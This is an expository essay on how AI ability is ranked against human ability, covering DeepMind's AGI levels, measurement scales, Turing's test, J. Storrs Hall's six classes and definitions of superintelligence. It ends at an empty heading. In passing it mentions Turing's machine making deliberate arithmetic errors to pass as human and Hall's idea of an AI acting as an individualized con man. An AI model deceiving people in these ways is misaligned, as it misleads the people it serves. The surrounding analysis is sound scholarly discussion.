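# Ranking machine intelligence against human ability, and whether the same scales fit enhanced humans

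## What it means to rank a mind against human ability

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system as below, at or above human level. Some have turned this comparison into formal schemes with named classes, percentages or scores. A related question is whether the same schemes could rank a person whose mind a drug or an implant has improved. Both the schemes and this question depend on a few ideas about ranking, mostly from psychology and statistics, and the example of a chess program shows why those ideas are necessary.

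"Human level" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the task and which humans are being compared. The chess engine Stockfish plays chess better than any human, and the Stockfish team said on releasing version 18 that this is true even on old or low-end hardware. But Stockfish can only play chess. It cannot add up a restaurant bill or explain in English why it moved a bishop, and a six-year-old would beat it at nearly everything except chess.

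### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, from generality, which is the range of tasks it does at a given standard. The paper classifies Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI" because it outperforms every human, but only on one clearly scoped task.

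The two measures are linked, since how general a system is depends on the standard of performance. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code as well as an average skilled adult, but did mathematics and most other tasks only about as well as an unskilled one. Those chatbots were therefore general by the unskilled standard but narrow by the skilled one. It is also unclear what counts as one task. Stockfish also plays Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, and someone has to decide whether that makes two tasks or one. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must master to count as general.

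Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that the DeepMind scheme classes systems only as "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). That seems right for systems that do many things and fail at many others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ considerably. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one definition that requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and another that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

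### Which people, and what the percentile leaves out

The reference group is the set of people a machine or person is ranked against. The percentile of a result is the percentage of that group that scores below it. If a town has 10,000 adults, 500 of whom play chess, a woman who plays better than 250 of those players is at the 50th percentile among them. With the same skill, she is at the 97.5th percentile among all the town's adults, because the 9,500 who never learned the game also score below her.

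Morris and colleagues use the stricter group. Above their lowest level of AI, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Chess ratings also depend on the group. Lichess, an online chess server, says that ratings only compare players within the same pool. Engines on the published lists have their own pool. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns that the numbers there, given in the traditional Elo rating system, come purely from games between computers. They therefore cannot be compared directly with a grandmaster's rating.

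Percentiles also can't measure differences between machines that outperform every human. In its developers' tests, version 18 of the chess engine Stockfish gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more over version 18. If version 17 already beat every person, all three versions have the same percentile rank among humans, even though the newest plays better.

A percentile is a norm-referenced ranking, which compares a person's result with other people's results. A criterion-referenced ranking compares it with a fixed standard. A driving test is criterion-referenced because whether a candidate passes depends only on her own driving. Suppose every chess player in the imaginary town improves by taking lessons, except the woman at the 50th percentile. Her percentile falls, though she plays as well as before. If the town instead tested whether she could always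 force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, her result would not change.

A fixed standard can also be higher than anything people achieve. In 2007 researchers worked out the result of perfect play in draughts from the opening position, which nobody has done for chess. This result gives a standard for draughts programs that doesn't depend on human players.

Many claims about human level mix the two methods. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Researchers have to study well-educated adults to find that level, which can then serve as a fixed criterion. The first step often goes wrong. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts "lack robust comparisons to human performance". If no suitable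 sample of people has taken the same test, "human level" on that test is a guess about how people would have done.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

The type of scale behind a ranking determines whether it makes sense to say that one system is twice as capable as another, or that the gap between two systems has halved. The usual vocabulary for types of scale comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946).

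An ordinal scale gives only an order. A version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* uses the hardness of minerals as an example. One mineral is harder than another, but the numbers don't measure how much harder. An interval scale has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. The zero in Celsius is only a convention, though, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity, and "twice as much" has a meaning only on such a scale. Temperature in kelvins and counts of objects are both ratio scales.

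Chess ranks players in order and also rates them on a scale with roughly equal steps. Magnus Carlsen stood first in the world ranking for December 2026 with a rating of 2804, and Fabiano Caruana was second with 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura also had 2792 and ranked behind Caruana only because he had played fewer games. A difference of one place therefore meant 12 rating points between first and second but none between second and third.

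The points themselves have a steadier meaning. The international chess federation gives a formula for them in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. If D is the difference between two players' ratings, the higher player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw a half, is approximately

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 200-point rating gap gives an expected score of about 0.76. Carlsen's 12-point lead over Caruana gives just under 0.52, close to a coin toss. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. FIDE (2023) calls the scale arbitrary. It has no true zero, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400.

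Equal differences in rating correspond to equal expected results, but the formula cannot establish whether they also correspond to equal differences in some underlying quantity of chess skill. Nor can a rating difference be calculated from the results when one side always wins. FIDE's rules treat the difference for a perfect score as indeterminate and list a notional 800. If a machine wins every game against people, it is clearly stronger than they are, but those results cannot be used to measure by how much.

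Percentiles contain less information because they give only rank order, so a gap of ten percentile points has no fixed size. For example, test makers adjust IQ scores to form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. On that curve, the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile is about 4 IQ points, and the step from the 89th to the 99th is more than 16.

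It is not clear that IQ points are equal steps either. The version of Stevens's table above lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval scales, but with a question mark. It lists raw test scores as ordinal. A raw score is often a count of right answers, and counts have a true zero, but twenty right answers are twice ten only as a count. If the second ten questions are much harder than the first, the person who gets all twenty may be far more than twice as able, though it is unclear what "twice as able" would mean. The scale type of a number depends on what someone wants it to measure, which is a reason not to apply the typology too strictly. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

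### Two minds and three tasks

Each comparison so far has involved a single task. Comparing minds across several tasks raises a new difficulty that better measurement does not remove. Here are three imaginary minds with their scores out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Mind B | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Mind C | 50 | 40 | 20 |

One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, so C ranks last however we weight the tasks. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A does better on two tasks and B does better on one. This is called a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

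Putting A and B into a single line takes weights, and the choice of weights decides who comes out on top. Counting wins gives every task one vote, and A leads by two to one. Taking the average puts B ahead, by 66.7 to 60, because B's lead on the third task is so large. More generally, give task 3 a weight of w and divide the rest equally between tasks 1 and 2. Then

A's total = 75(1 − w) + 30w
B's total = 55(1 − w) + 90w

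and the two totals are equal when w = 0.25. If the third task counts for less than a quarter of the whole, A ranks higher; if it counts for more, B does. Neither mind has changed in the meantime. The sums also assume that a point on task 1 is worth as much as a point on task 3, and an ordinal scale cannot support that assumption.

A ranking can try to avoid adding scores together. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) keeps a separate score for each family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory or tool use, and uses the agent's worst result within each family. An agent reaches a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. With a threshold of 50 on all three tasks, B would qualify and A would not, because A scored 30 on one of them. Morris and colleagues require a given standard on only "most" tasks, so A would qualify too. Both rules still involve a judgement about what matters, but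 it is made in setting the thresholds and deciding what counts as "most" rather than in choosing weights.

Stockfish and an ordinary adult are an extreme case of A and B. Neither dominates the other, because Stockfish is better at chess and the adult is better at almost everything else.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed an early and famous comparison of machine and human behaviour that did not rank them. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that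 in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

The interrogator judges whether the player seems human. The rate of wrong guesses therefore measures resemblance, and a machine can be unlike a person by being too good. In one of Turing's sample questions, the player must add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes, since its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. The interrogator would recognize both a machine that adds perfectly in an instant and one that cannot add at all, but the verdict would not show which of them was above human level.

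Turing saw that the game was lopsided, since a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also considered it a very strong objection that machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He answered that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. That is fair for machines that succeed, but we still learn almost nothing when a machine fails. Morris and colleagues doubt the value of success as well, because modern language models pass some versions of the test, and in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

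The paper's lasting idea is to judge machines by their behaviour and leave consciousness aside. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Morris and colleagues take much the same position on AGI. They require neither consciousness nor humanlike understanding, and they note that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious.

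A system's rank also doesn't depend on its inner workings. Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, which no grandmaster does, but this doesn't affect its rank at chess. Inner workings matter more when someone wants to infer from a rank what else a system can do. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure skill and not intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. A teacher who hears that a ten-year-old plays chess at master level might guess that the child would learn some other game quickly, but the same guess about Stockfish would be wrong.

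## Hall's six classes, from hypohuman to hyperhuman

The American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall sorts AI into six classes in "Kinds of Minds," chapter 15 of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). He names each class with a Greek prefix, and he wanted the names to show how any expected level of AI compares with the other levels and with human intelligence. His curriculum vitae lists a doctorate in computer science and a term as president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit best known for promoting nanotechnology.

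| Class | Prefix means | What Hall means | Hall's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | below, under | Not quite as smart as people, and subject to them | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots; most AI of 2007 |
| Diahuman | through, across | Crossing the range of human intelligence | At first, AI that learns poorly and can do only simple jobs, like some people |
| Parahuman | alongside | Built around theories of how people work | Cynthia Breazeal's sociable robots at MIT |
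| Allohuman | other, different | Unlike people in senses, mental machinery or motives | Mr Spock, or an intelligent ant |
| Epihuman | upon, after | Just above the range of individual people | A thousand very bright people on one project |
| Hyperhuman | over, above | Far above that range | A thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated |

Four of Hall's six classes are levels of ability: hypohuman, diahuman, epihuman and hyperhuman. Parahuman and allohuman describe how an AI is designed, and Hall says that either can apply at any level. The table keeps Hall's order, which is therefore not a single ranking by ability.

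### Levels and designs

Hall uses "hypo" in two senses. In English words such as hypothermia it means below normal, but in the original Greek it could also mean under someone's moral or legal authority. Asimov's robots are mostly hypohuman in both senses, since they are a little less clever than people and have to obey them. But a system can be hypohuman in only one sense. Stockfish plays chess far above human level but does only what its user tells it to, while a computer worm that has escaped from its author is much stupider than any person but obeys nobody. Hall's four levels rank ability, so the second sense of "hypo" has no counterpart at the higher levels. Whether a more capable AI should stay under human authority is a moral question that can't be settled by the label.

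Designers of parahuman AI start from a theory of how people think and behave. Hall traces the idea to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control systems, which treated people as parts of the machinery they used. He imagines a parahuman teacher that models how each student absorbs the material and finds the best way to present it. An AI with the same skill could serve an advertiser or a politician as what he calls an individualized con man. One early cybernetic theory dealt with anti-aircraft guns, and Hall points out that the pilot under fire was also an unwilling part of that system.

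An allohuman AI might rely on learned physics where people rely on instincts about falling objects, or it might have quite different motives. Hall expected the differences in motives and communication to matter most. He thought built-in abilities gave less of an advantage over learned ones than people suppose, and he used reading as an example. Nobody picks up reading naturally, as children pick up speech, yet practised readers read much faster than they can talk.

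A toy robot that recognizes a child's face is both parahuman and hypohuman. An AI that did the work of a thousand people could be parahuman if its makers built it to advise patients, or allohuman if they gave it no human senses or drives. Hall calls people strongly parahuman too, because so many of our innate skills are for dealing with each other. He expected the distinction between parahuman and allohuman to fade as AI advanced, since a capable enough system could learn whatever it needed for either role.

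Hall did not keep design and level entirely separate. In *AI*, a later, undated Foresight Institute post, he equates asking whether AI is possible with asking whether diahuman AI is possible. He then suggests defining intelligence as the range of things humans can do, done as flexibly as humans do them and "learned the way humans learn them". On that definition, an allohuman AI that could do everything a person can, but had learned it in an alien way, would not count as diahuman. The 2007 chapter has no such requirement, which seems better because it lets us judge a system's ability before we know how the system acquired it.

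### Why "diahuman" and not "human-equivalent"

Hall thought the idea of human equivalence misleading, though he was tempted to call the second level human-equivalent. By 2007 chess programs were beyond the human scale, while programs for reading and writing had not reached it. If a machine passes the best human at chess in one decade, at writing in the next and at housework in a third, there is no year in which it is equivalent to a person. Throughout, it is better at some things and worse at others, like minds A and B in the earlier example.

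The human range is also wide, and an AI could match someone who struggles with simple jobs long before it matched Leonardo da Vinci. Hall therefore uses "diahuman" for the period when AI abilities cross this range, and applies it to a single system only by extension. This is how he could write both that most AI of 2007 was hypohuman and that AI was entering the early diahuman phase, because the most advanced work can enter a phase before most systems do. If a program is called diahuman, we may also learn more about when it was built than about what it can do.

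The more familiar story of AI has no such stretch. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes it as three eras: a long one in which AI is inferior to people, a short-lived one in which it matches them, and a mysterious one in which it exceeds them. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI would take to get from the level of a normal human to that of Einstein. She rejected the simple version of the common argument from brain size that it would take hardly any time, though she found that a subtler reading of the evidence might support it. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall estimated that about a decade would pass between the first general, self-developing AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people.

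Hall considers "autogenous", or self-directed, learning the core of the diahuman phase. At the start of the phase, an AI learns badly and needs training for each simple job. By the end, it works out what it needs to know and learns it without anyone telling it to. Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) had already called a program that learns and extends itself the "key watershed" in AI.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), a journal paper based on another chapter of the book, gives the reasons. Turing had proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. According to Hall, the field had instead spent half a century programming adult skills directly and was close to having a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow. The existing learning programs had stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest and worked well at first.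 Many researchers concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit. This view is known as the bootstrap fallacy because it treats the hope of such a machine as a fallacy.

Hall disagreed. He granted that animals learn only up to a ceiling, and that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. But the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn, and he reasoned that anyone who could build a human-level machine could build one that imitates that community. If he is right, an AI with installed skills can do only what its programmers thought of, whereas one that directs its own learning can cross the rest of the human range. The weak part of the argument is the step from one machine to a whole scientific community, because Hall accounts only for the minds and a community also needs laboratories, disagreements and time.

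### A thousand people, and a thousand of those

To picture an AI at the epihuman level, one of the two upper levels, Hall suggests taking the ten smartest people you know, removing their egos and copying each of them a hundred times, to get a thousand bright people willing to work on the same project. He also suggests imagining one very bright person who has a thousand times as long to do any task. Such an AI could stand in for a fairly large company or an academic field. Hall estimated that about a thousand top people were then working on the basic questions of AI, so an epihuman AI could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving AI.

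A hyperhuman AI is a thousand of those, joined so closely that it could grasp all of science as one body of knowledge. Hall chose "hyper" over the "super" of Vinge's "superhuman intelligence" and Bostrom's "superintelligence" because it tends to suggest a greater excess, as hypersonic flight is faster than supersonic. He thought any single idea or action of a hyperhuman AI could be explained to us, but the volume and pace would leave us further and further behind, much as any one scientist is already behind science as a whole.

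So the lower two levels compare abilities and the upper two count people, which leaves a gap between them. An AI worth fifty bright people is above any individual, so it fits "just above the range", but it falls well short of a thousand people.

The count is also too low to support Hall's claim that each hyperhuman AI would be as productive as the whole human race. A thousand times a thousand is a million bright people. *Self-improving AI* puts the share of people who become scientists or engineers at roughly 1 per cent, which would be over 60 million of the more than six billion people alive in 2007. Even if the true share were a tenth of that, a million would still be a minority of the world's scientists and engineers. The close integration of the parts has to make up the difference, and Hall doesn't estimate how much it adds.

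His figures for speed are easier to check. He lists what a human-level AI could do if it ran a thousand times as fast as a person:

- produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. A 40-year working life divided by 1,000 is 0.04 years, or 14.6 days, so this is right. If the machine never rested it would need less: 40 years at 2,000 working hours a year is 80,000 hours, and a thousandth of that is 80 hours, or a little over three days.
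- write a book, with research, in two or three hours. This corresponds to 2,000 to 3,000 human hours, or between a year and a year and a half of full-time work, which is reasonable.
- take a college course in ten minutes. This corresponds to about 167 hours of study, which is also reasonable.
- read an average book in one second. This corresponds to under 17 minutes for a person, which is far too fast. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a book of 90,000 words, so the machine would take about 22 seconds.

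Hall derives the thousandfold speed from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. He says that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on machinery of the same cost would run a thousand times as fast. That requires speed to double every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. His 2006 essay assumes this rate, with the computing power that $1,000 buys rising a thousandfold each decade. But people usually state Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 or 24 months, which would make the software only about 100 or 32 times as fast after ten years.

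| Doubling time | Speed-up after 10 years | Time for 40 years' work | Years to reach a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times | 2 weeks | 10 |
| 18 months | about 100 times | nearly 5 months | 15 |
| 24 months | 32 times | 15 months | 20 |

Better software could make up the difference, but Hall's prediction explicitly concerns "the same software", so those gains wouldn't count toward it. Chapter 20 of *Beyond AI* says that advances in algorithms have tended to speed programs up about as much as advances in hardware. If each doubled speed every two years, together they would make programs 32 × 32, or 1,024, times faster in a decade.

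### Whether a thousand people equal a thousandfold time

Hall treats his two descriptions of an epihuman AI as interchangeable, and for some work they are. If a school has 1,000 exam papers that each take an hour to mark, 1,000 teachers can finish in an hour, and so can one teacher who works 1,000 times as fast.

Suppose a mathematical proof has 1,000 steps, each of which takes a mathematician a day to find and depends on the one before. One mathematician would need 1,000 days to finish it. Having a thousand mathematicians would barely shorten that, because nobody can begin the second step until someone has found the first, but a mathematician who thinks a thousand times as fast would finish in a day.

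Most projects lie somewhere in between. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N people share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one person by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. A thousand people can work about 91 times as fast as one person if 1 per cent of the work must be done in sequence, but just under 10 times as fast if 10 per cent must be. These are upper limits, since colleagues also spend time explaining things to each other.

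Other tasks favour the crowd. A thousand botanists can watch seedlings in a thousand valleys over one summer. A single fast thinker can't, because she can't be in a thousand places at once and thinking faster doesn't shorten the summer. So the two models describe different abilities, and neither is better for every task. Which ability we get from better hardware depends on how the hardware improves. Faster processors can speed up one line of thought, but a thousand more processors of the old speed are closer to a thousand extra colleagues.

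Neither picture covers a difference in the quality of thought. Hall writes in *Self-improving AI* that people generally think da Vinci, Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people couldn't have seen, however long they took. He asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 improved itself at an accelerating rate. The same paper also offers an analogy for the opposite view, in which a small animal eats in nibbles and a large one in gulps, but the small one could eventually eat all the same food. If minds above some threshold are like that, extra time can make up for less talent, but otherwise a thousand copies of a mediocre thinker can't match a good one. Hall's examples avoid the issue by starting with very bright people. His use of copies raises a separate problem, because a thousand people made from ten originals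 would share ten sets of blind spots.

If a thousand cooperating people set the standard, any well-run company of that size already meets it. The economist Glen Weyl takes this view in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), where he says that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies and religions. Hall would probably answer that an epihuman AI is one agent with one purpose. That may be a real advantage in coordination, but we can infer little from it about how clever each part is.

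### The classes applied to AI systems of 2026

Of the four levels, only hyperhuman is easy to rule out. Hall requires each hyperhuman AI to be as productive as the whole human race, and no AI system of 2026 is.

The label "hypohuman" still fits a spam filter but no longer fits the abilities of the strongest language models. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such models had more general knowledge than any living person by early 2023, and later ones outscored experts with doctorates on science questions that demand reasoning. Hall gave reading and writing as examples of abilities that had not reached the human scale, but Morris and colleagues rated the short essays of 2023 chatbots as highly as those of an average skilled adult. Hall's objection to "human-equivalent" still holds even though those examples are outdated, because Stockfish can't write an essay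 and a chatbot without a body can't pour coffee.

The field therefore meets the general description of the diahuman phase, with abilities crossing the human range at different times. Self-directed learning, the core of that phase, is harder to judge. A language model connected to a search engine can identify a missing fact, look it up and use it. If its software lets it keep notes, it can use the fact again next week. In that sense it directs its own learning. But its developers still decide on the training that changes the model itself, and looking something up is usually not as good as learning it. Hall's definition doesn't specify how lasting or deep the learning has to be, so current systems meet it only if it is read loosely.

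Language models meet some of the epihuman criteria for speed. A model that produces 40 words a second could write 90,000 words in under forty minutes, well within Hall's two or three hours. Hall sets no standard of quality for judging whether the result is a book "with ample research". He also doesn't say how to judge whether a book has been read "with full comprehension". A model can take in the text quickly and answer questions about it, but people disagree about how many right answers amount to comprehension.

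Hall's main epihuman test is whether an AI could stand in for a sizeable company or a field of research, which takes much more than exam results can show. Someone else chooses the questions in an exam, but an AI replacing a research field would also have to choose them and discover, sometimes years later, that an answer was wrong. Hall does not say how long an AI would have to do this, or how much human help it could have, so it would be hard to tell when one had passed.

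It is also unclear what counts as one AI. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, which closely resembles Hall's thousand duplicated people. Chapter 15 defines an epihuman AI as a single system, but chapter 20 calls AI epihuman when the total AI effort on a project begins to rival that of the human researchers. In the second usage, a thousand copies could qualify together even if none would alone. But they would have to do the work of a thousand very bright people, and running a thousand copies doesn't show that they can.

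The terms parahuman and allohuman also fit present systems, but they hardly distinguish one system from another. A chatbot is parahuman because its makers train it on human writing and build it to talk with people. It is also allohuman because it has no childhood or hunger and may never have had a sense of touch. Hall said the two terms could "largely" be contrasted, which was reasonable when the obvious examples were a sociable robot and an intelligent ant.

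### Later use and criticism

In 2007 Hall placed AI at the start of the diahuman phase, but in the later Foresight Institute post he called all existing AI "distinctly hypohuman". He added that known techniques could produce an AI at the border of the two levels, equivalent to "a dull but functional human", if someone paid for a huge project to combine them. He seems to have switched from rating the leading edge of AI to rating what a complete system could do, and the word "diahuman" can be applied to either.

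Later work parallels Hall's vocabulary for learning more closely than his six classes. Yampolskiy (2015), a survey of self-improving software, lists "autogenous intelligence" and "bootstrap fallacy" among its keywords.

In an early review of *Beyond AI* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) praised the chapters on consciousness and ethics and did not mention the classes, but his main complaint affects them. Hall expected no single epihuman AI to "rock the boat", and he called the idea of one AI gaining control of the world by its own efforts "ludicrous". In chapter 20 he argued that the first diahuman AI researcher would add only one more scientist to the field, and that progress would speed up perceptibly only once AI's total contribution rivalled that of the human researchers. Peter agreed that some sudden takeover scenarios were implausibly fast, but objected that if AIs improve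 at different rates for long enough, the gaps between them could still become so large that most of the book's discussion of ethics would be irrelevant.

Hall's own numbers strengthen the objection. Each step from epihuman to hyperhuman takes a thousand times more computing power, which he assumes the same money will buy after ten years. His 2006 essay also shows that a million dollars buys the computing power that a thousand dollars will buy a decade later. If hardware were all that mattered, a rich enough developer could be a class ahead of its poorer rivals.

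## What counts as above human level

Hall measured the upper end of his scale in numbers of bright people. Most other writers compare above-human AI with a single person, though they differ on which person, how much better the AI must be, and at what. The best-known definitions come from the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

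### From Good to Chalmers

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be far better than the best individual at every intellectual activity. A machine that far exceeded everyone at mathematics, law and engineering, but wrote jokes only as well as a good comedian, would not qualify.

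Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. This argument relies on only one of the activities in the definition. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines could start the explosion even if it was worse than people at other activities. The definition may also be too weak in one respect, because teams design computers, and a machine can be cleverer than every member of a team without being able to replace the team. Good doesn't specify how far the machine must surpass any one person, so we can't tell whether his margin covers the difference. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

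In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and described four routes to it. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that we could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human intellect itself. Only the first route involves a machine alone. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so whether a machine counts as above human level depends partly on whether we compare it to people with their tools or without them.

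Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence, though he doesn't specify whether an AI has to exceed the average person or the best one. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed, though he finds it hard to say exactly what. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. If it wouldn't, speed can't make up for whatever dogs lack, and a sped-up human mind may likewise miss things that a strongly superhuman one would see.

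Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives more exact definitions. "AI" is any artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a computer copy of an average person's mind remains AI however fast it runs, although Vinge would call the fast copy weakly superhuman.

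Chalmers defines AI++ as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, which requires more than an ordinal scale. Suppose a test gives a mouse 1 point and the most intelligent human 1,000. AI++ then begins at 1,999 points if distance means the difference between scores, and at 1,000,000 if it means their ratio. Chalmers admits that his argument for AI++ can fail if someone rescales the measure, for example by taking logarithms, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. That seems fair, but it leaves the threshold vague, since few people have firm intuitions about how far above a mouse they are.

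AI+ might also never lead to AI++. Chalmers considers the possibility that each generation of AI designs a better one but the gains shrink, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5. If the gains keep halving, they compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. An AI that started slightly above the best human would stay fairly close to that level.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It requires only an ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and a second ability that rises with the first, such as some kind of reasoning. Because this version has no total score, it avoids the problem of ranking minds A and B. But its conclusion is narrower, since a machine might far exceed us at programming and the abilities that rise with it, yet be ordinary at everything else.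 Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise in this way than that the capacity to be happy would.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but the third chapter, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, requires superiority only in "many very general cognitive domains". A machine that was superb at science, business and strategy but poor at poetry would meet this looser definition.

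A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain, detailed enough to work as the original does. A copy running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system. Bostrom counts existing groups as cognitive systems, even humankind as a whole, so this standard is much higher than the one for speed superintelligence. He says a 50 per cent rise in the world's population would not meet it. His imagined planet MegaEarth, which has our technology and a million times our population, would meet it. If a Newton or an Einstein arises once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

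Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He takes "vastly" to mean that its quality of intelligence exceeds ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Chalmers sets a stricter test by using a mouse for the comparison. Bostrom also notes that people with congenital amusia cannot recognize a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. A person can therefore lack one talent without lacking general ability, so there may be talents that all humans lack. A mind with one of those talents could do things that we can't do through general cleverness.

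Bostrom's fourth chapter adds two baselines, both fixed at 2014 levels. The human baseline is a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The civilization baseline is the combined ability of all humanity, which is about the level Hall's hyperhuman AI would reach. Bostrom calls an AI vastly above the civilization baseline a "strong superintelligence". By "strong" he means a larger amount of ability, whereas Vinge means a different kind of thinking.

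| Category | Who is exceeded | By how much | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | The cleverest individual | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Weak superhumanity (Vinge) | People, group not stated | In speed only; his example is a million times | Not stated |
| Strong superhumanity (Vinge) | People, group not stated | By more than speed | Not stated |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | Any amount | An overall measure of intelligence |
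| AI++ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human | As far as that human exceeds a mouse | An overall measure of intelligence |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | A human intellect | Several orders of magnitude in speed | All that a human intellect can do |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Any existing mind or group | Vastly | Many very general domains |
| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | The human mind | As far as people exceed chimpanzees, or further | Complex tasks that matter to people |
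| Strong superintelligence (Bostrom) | All of humanity together, as of 2014 | Vastly | General intellectual ability |

A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would be AI+, but Good and Bostrom would both want more.

### Three hard cases

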